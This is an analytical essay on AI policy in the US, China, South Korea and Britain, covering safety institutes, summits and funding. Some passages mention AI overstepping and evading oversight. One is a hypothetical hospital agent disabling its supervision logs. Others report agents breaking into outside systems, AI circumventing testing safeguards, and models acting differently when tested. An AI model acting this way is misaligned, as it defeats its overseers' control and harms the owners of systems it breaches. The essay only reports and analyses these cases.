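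In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to ban states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Almost none of the senators who put free enterprise first used the vote to protect it. Governors of both parties, child-safety groups and musicians had campaigned against the ban, and many senators disliked taking powers from their own states.

Trump then tried other ways to block state AI laws. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws he considered too burdensome. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to do it. Not every bill in Congress followed the White House's vision. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that in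 September two Democratic senators, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, proposed a permanent AI Safety Board and fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, according to surveys that Uuk mentions. If Congress now passes stricter rules while Trump still promises American dominance, elections will explain the change better than the White House's vision. So far, that vision explains federal executive policy fairly well but American regulation as a whole poorly.

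### China and South Korea

China's leaders want to lead the world in AI as much as America's do, yet China had binding rules on AI before the European Union did. Regulations on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, on deepfakes in January 2023, and on generative AI that August. Companies that offer chatbots to the public must register them with the authorities and keep their output in line with "core socialist values". China's 2017 AI plan had called for initial AI laws by 2025 and for AI that helps to maintain social stability, so the regulations' timing and content fit the vision. But the Communist Party had controlled online content for two decades before the plan, and would very probably have extended those controls to chatbots without it.

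The rules on generative AI also changed while the vision and the leaders stayed the same. The April 2023 draft required companies to make sure that what their chatbots produced was true and accurate, which no company could have done reliably. By July, officials required only effective measures to improve accuracy and had exempted systems that companies do not offer to the public. Companies and scholars had objected to the draft, and the economy was weak, so practical concerns explain the softening better than any change in vision. The vision had always included both growth and order, so it was broad enough to fit either version of the rules.

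In South Korea, too, regulation only partly matches the national vision. Its governments have long envisioned national development through technology, which suggests promoting AI rather than restraining it. Yet in December 2024 the National Assembly passed one of the first comprehensive AI laws outside the EU, almost unanimously and during a crisis over the president's declaration of martial law. The law, called the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. It combines support for industry with duties for "high-impact" systems in areas such as hiring, lending and health care, a category that closely resembles the EU's "high-risk" one.

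The penalties reflect the vision of development better than the categories do. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), compared with €15 million in the EU, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. South Korean lawmakers seem to have borrowed much of the law's form from Europe but made it lenient enough not to hinder their own companies.

South Korea also borrowed from the United States. It applies extra safety duties to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, and California and New York chose the same figure. There is no particular engineering reason to set the threshold there rather than at half or twice that amount, and the EU set its own ten times lower, so the shared number is good evidence of copying. All three have kept it even though Trump revoked the order.

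## Do AI strategies set safety priorities?

Governments that promise safe AI may have different dangers in mind. A hospital that lets an AI agent schedule its operations could face four of them. If the agent books two patients into the same theatre at the same time, it is an unreliable product. If it keeps moving patients who speak little English to the back of the queue, it violates their rights. If foreign spies use it to steal medical records, it threatens national security. And if it turns off the logs that staff use to supervise it, because they slow it down, the hospital has started to lose control of it.

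The EU's expert guidelines of 2019 and Joe Biden's blueprint of 2022 dealt mostly with reliability and rights. Donald Trump's Action Plan of 2025 put national security first. Governments were late to include loss of control in official policy. Barack Obama's White House discussed superintelligent machines in 2016 but concluded that such long-term worries should have little effect on current policy.

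Translation adds to the confusion because the Chinese word *anquan*, like the German *Sicherheit*, covers both safety and security, so a translator has to choose one. An official who spends more on one may do nothing for the other. For example, better encryption would keep spies out of a hospital's records but wouldn't stop its AI agent from treating some patients unfairly.

### Three narratives of risk

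Oldenburg and Papyshev compare one manifesto from each of three groups that disagree about which AI risks matter. They ask what future each manifesto describes, who gains and who loses in it, what role science plays, and how much people can still change.

| Narrative | Text | Main fear | Policy favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | A superintelligent AI disempowers or kills everyone | International agreement to halt or strictly limit development, with a global "off switch" |
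| Accelerationism | *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the investor Marc Andreessen | Stagnation caused by regulation | Free markets and as few rules as possible |
| Critical AI scholarship | *Research Philosophy* (2022), by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) | AI deepens existing inequality | Paid participation by affected communities, and a right to refuse harmful systems |

The two researchers conclude that all three groups treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the group's own remedy. They call this determinism, but that term is too strong, because an engineer who warns that a bridge will fall unless someone repairs it doesn't think the collapse is inevitable. Their complaint is fairer when they direct it at the belief that only one remedy can work, since that belief narrows what officials will consider.

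The paper also matches the narratives to policies. Trump's 2025 order on American leadership resembles accelerationism, and the paper finds parts of the existential risk narrative in the work of Britain's AI Security Institute. But it leaves the question of how the ideas reached policymakers to future interviews. A resemblance between a manifesto and a policy is weak evidence that the manifesto influenced the policy, particularly when a single text represents each group. MIRI's proposals, for example, are more drastic than those of many researchers who fear loss of control, some of whom work for AI companies or governments.

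None of the three manifestos is mainly about national security, though the US and UK governments have recently organised much of their safety work around it. The study therefore leaves out what may be the most influential narrative of risk.

Oldenburg and Papyshev would rather governments judged rules by their observed results and monitored AI systems continuously instead of assigning them to fixed categories. This approach would suit software that ranks job applicants, because a regulator can find its mistakes and order corrections. It would be less suited to the risk of losing control of an AI system if the first serious failure might be irreversible.

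### From safety to action to impact

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and mentioned problems with controlling them. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks.

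France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment, jobs and the environment. The American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. About 60 countries signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. British officials complained that it did not sufficiently address national security. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, where delegates talked mainly about access to computing and benefits for poorer countries. Companies made new promises in Delhi, but these concerned data on how people use AI and testing in more languages.

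Each host chose its own summit's title, so the changing titles partly reflect the hosts' aims and may overstate any worldwide retreat from safety. France wanted investors, and India wanted to speak for developing countries. Some of the safety work also continued. Governments at Bletchley had commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and editions came out shortly before both the Paris and Delhi meetings.

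The companies' promises are better evidence that the agenda mattered. In Seoul they voluntarily promised to set limits on dangerous capabilities, but their voluntary promises in Delhi covered milder subjects. However, companies make such promises when the promises demand little of them, and by 2026 the leading developers already had the kind of safety plans they had promised in Seoul.

### Britain's institute

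Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute at Bletchley. He had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind earlier that year, and he recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the Labour government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

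The main subject the institute dropped was bias. Before the change, it had released software for testing models and had worked with its American counterpart to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. By May 2026, its researchers had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested. One team took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips. Another tested whether models could carry out a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a skilled person 20 hours.

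The AI Security Institute also kept some work that the word "security" does not describe well. In 2025 its researchers published a study on how chatbots can change people's political opinions, and they also examine whether models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. In March 2026 the institute still listed "safeguards, alignment, and control" among its fields of research. Alignment means making a model pursue the goals its developers intend, so it addresses the fear of losing control of AI more than the fear of foreign spies.

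The government's funding commitment to the institute grew from £100 million in 2023 to £360 million by May 2026. The institute's technical staff grew from about 30 in the spring of 2024 to more than 100 two years later. In *Our 2025 year in review*, its director, Beaumont (2025), wrote that its mission had "sharpened and accelerated" that year. Directors usually make such claims, but the growth in staff and funding supports this one.

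The institute's research would probably have changed much more if the new name had reflected a new vision and that vision had steered its work. The name may instead have protected the research. In early 2025 the American government was hostile to "AI safety", and calling the same research "security" may have made it easier to continue and to keep working with American companies. On this reading, ministers changed their language so that they could keep their policy. This is plausible, but confirming it would require internal papers from that winter.

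### America's institute

The American institute began under Biden as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

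Here the new vision did affect the work. Trump's Action Plan of July 2025 called for CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, including how far they repeated the Communist Party's "talking points". In September the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It judged them less capable and less secure than American ones and measured how often they repeated inaccurate party narratives. A standards agency might well have tested DeepSeek's models under any president, since they were popular and cheap, but it is unlikely to have measured their repetition of party narratives without the instruction.

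CAISI also continued the Biden-era work of testing American models with the British institute. That September, OpenAI and Anthropic both described weaknesses that the two institutes had helped them find.

The institute's budget barely changed between two presidents with opposite views of AI safety. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2024, while Biden was president, and never granted his larger request for 2025. For fiscal 2026 Congress again appropriated up to $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Neither president's vision steered this small budget, probably because Congress sets the amount and had other priorities.

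Britain's £360 million (about $480 million) covers several years, so it isn't directly comparable with one American appropriation. But even spread over ten years, it would be about $48 million a year, nearly five times what CAISI gets.

In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give the centre a basis in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

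The centre has also had trouble keeping its directors. The first left in February 2025. Chris Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). A month earlier, Trump had invited developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. A government that prioritises safety testing would normally fund it and fill that post.

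### How much public money goes to safety

Governments seldom list spending on AI safety research separately, so estimates of its share depend on what they include. A narrow count for the United States includes only CAISI's $10 million, which equals about 0.17 percent of the $5.9 billion that federal agencies spent on AI grants and contracts in 2024.

This count is too low because other agencies also fund safety research. In 2023, for example, the NSF announced $10.9 million in grants for safer learning systems, partly funded by private donors. Another programme of that size would raise the share to about 0.35 percent. Including every project on reliability, such as making medical software more accurate, would give a much higher figure, but it would also count a good deal of ordinary engineering.

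In July 2026, American officials pledged $5 billion to bring AI into government-backed science, though they expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The pledge is 500 times CAISI's annual budget. That ratio fits a vision of winning a race, but it would also fit ordinary enthusiasm for a tool that had started to produce results.

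Britain seems to be at the other extreme. In October 2026 the government announced AI spending ahead of its budget. The listed items add up to £621 million, of which £415 million (67 percent) is for security, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). But the details in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) show that only some of this money is for making AI itself safe.

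| Item | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Detecting and treating dangerous diseases, partly with AI |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing AI models and developing standards for them |
| Vulnerability centre | £70 million | Finding weak points in important computer systems with AI |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Defending against hackers with AI |

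Only the institute's £120 million, 19 percent of the listed total, is mainly for understanding the dangers of AI models. The other three programmes mostly use AI against germs and hackers, which AI may also make more dangerous. The British share is therefore 67 percent if "safety" includes national defence and 19 percent if it does not.

The British and American percentages also have different denominators. The British figure is a share of one package of new spending, which includes investment in companies, while the American figure is a share of a year's grants and contracts. They can't show that Britain devotes a hundred times as much of its AI research money to safety as America does. The institutes' budgets are a more reliable comparison, and the gap between them is large enough to remain under any reasonable way of counting.

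### China's warnings

On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, presumably from the choice of training data to the model's retirement, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

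Chinese officials had already expressed the fear of losing control of AI, though more mildly. The Party's Central Committee called for a system of AI safety oversight in July 2024. A technical committee that writes cybersecurity standards published a framework for AI risks that September, and the framework's 2025 revision covered loss of control at greater length. Chinese documents also often say that technology should be "controllable", but officials frequently use the word to mean that China should not depend on foreign suppliers, rather than to warn about superintelligence.

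Some of these words have real institutions behind them. China's existing chatbot rules give regulators a register of models and the power to keep a product off the market, and a life-cycle standard could use both. But regulators built these tools mainly to control the content chatbots produce for the public. A regulator who is good at finding forbidden political content may not know how to tell whether an AI agent is hiding its actions from its operators.

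China's institutions for research on loss of control look weaker. The China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to the foreign institutes, dates from February 2025 and is a network of existing universities and laboratories rather than a new agency with its own large staff. The November statements came with no budget comparable to Britain's. They are best read as a change in what officials can worry about openly, which could come before a change in spending or take its place.

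Foreign policy may explain some of the essay's tone. It was about global governance, and in 2025 China had proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, based in Shanghai. A government that wants to host such an organisation has a reason to describe dangers that no country can handle alone. Chinese companies' best models are also some months behind the leading American ones, so China would lose less than the United States from limits on the most advanced models. Because of these motives, the essay alone can't show what Chinese leaders would give up for safety, even if the fear is sincere. The standards will be better evidence, particularly if they require tests that delay popular Chinese models.

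### Did events set the priorities?

The simplest rival explanation is that governments reacted to what AI systems did. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from the public because it feared people could use the model to find and exploit security flaws. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for testing, and it published its results six days after the announcement. By May the Trump administration was considering vetting models under rules that resembled the British approach. Neither the president nor his administration's stated vision had changed, so the arrival of a more capable model explains the American shift better than any strategy does.

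That summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems. In September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). One reason they gave was that AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access". They asked for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could verify compliance.

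The foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates signed. The Emirates' AI strategy had mentioned few dangers, so it cannot explain the signature. Nor can an election, since the same families have ruled throughout. The likely causes are events or the wish to join a diplomatic initiative that others had started.

Everyone had seen the same incidents, so events can't explain why some countries didn't sign. The original signatories did not include the United States, China or the four countries that had hosted the AI summits (Britain, South Korea, France and India), though the statement remained open to others. Having a safety institute also made little difference. Of the nine countries The Star lists as having one, only Australia, Canada and Singapore had signed. Economic interest explains the split better than vision does, because most of the signatories have no company that trains the most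 powerful models, and a government finds it easier to demand mandatory tests when foreign companies will pay for them.

Britain's recent statements on AI safety have closely followed events. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, from Hürriyet Daily News, links the October funding to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that humans "must always retain control over AI systems", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). A week earlier an attack had forced services at the ministry for work and pensions offline, and he said its speed suggested the attackers had used AI. He added that AI had assisted more attacks in November than in the six months before.

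An election cannot explain this change, since Burnham took over in July from Keir Starmer, a member of the same party. In the United States, the 2024 election clearly led to CAISI's new name and its work on Chinese models. The November 2026 midterms came too late to explain any of the American decisions described here.

Burnham's speech also suggests how an old vision can affect the response to new events. He was drawing on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, and found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*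 (2026). Sunak's government had founded the institute under another name three years earlier, partly out of fear of losing control of AI, and it was still there to advise Burnham. Without it, he might have treated the attack on the ministry as a problem of weak passwords and old computers.

Funding is a rough measure of how much the events of 2026 added. Britain had committed £360 million to the institute before the summer's incidents, and the October announcement increased that by a third, adding £120 million. The larger, earlier commitment was also partly a response to events, since Sunak acted in the year after ChatGPT's release.

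AI companies may have influenced both decisions. Sunak met the heads of three of them before he founded the institute, and Burnham spoke to two of the same men two days before his speech. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in model credits to the new biosecurity laboratory. These executives hold a vanguard vision in which AI is very dangerous but worth building quickly, and a prime minister who hears it from them may adopt it. But they know more than anyone else about what their models can do, so their warnings are evidence about events as well as attempts to persuade.

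Britain has not yet imposed safety requirements on those companies. In May its institute had no regulatory power and received no information about how developers train their models. In November Burnham created a cabinet committee on AI and promised to seek a G20 agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency in 2027. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. The bill he promised to pass would toughen cybersecurity duties for hospitals, power companies and data centres, but developers of frontier models would still decide how much to show the institute.
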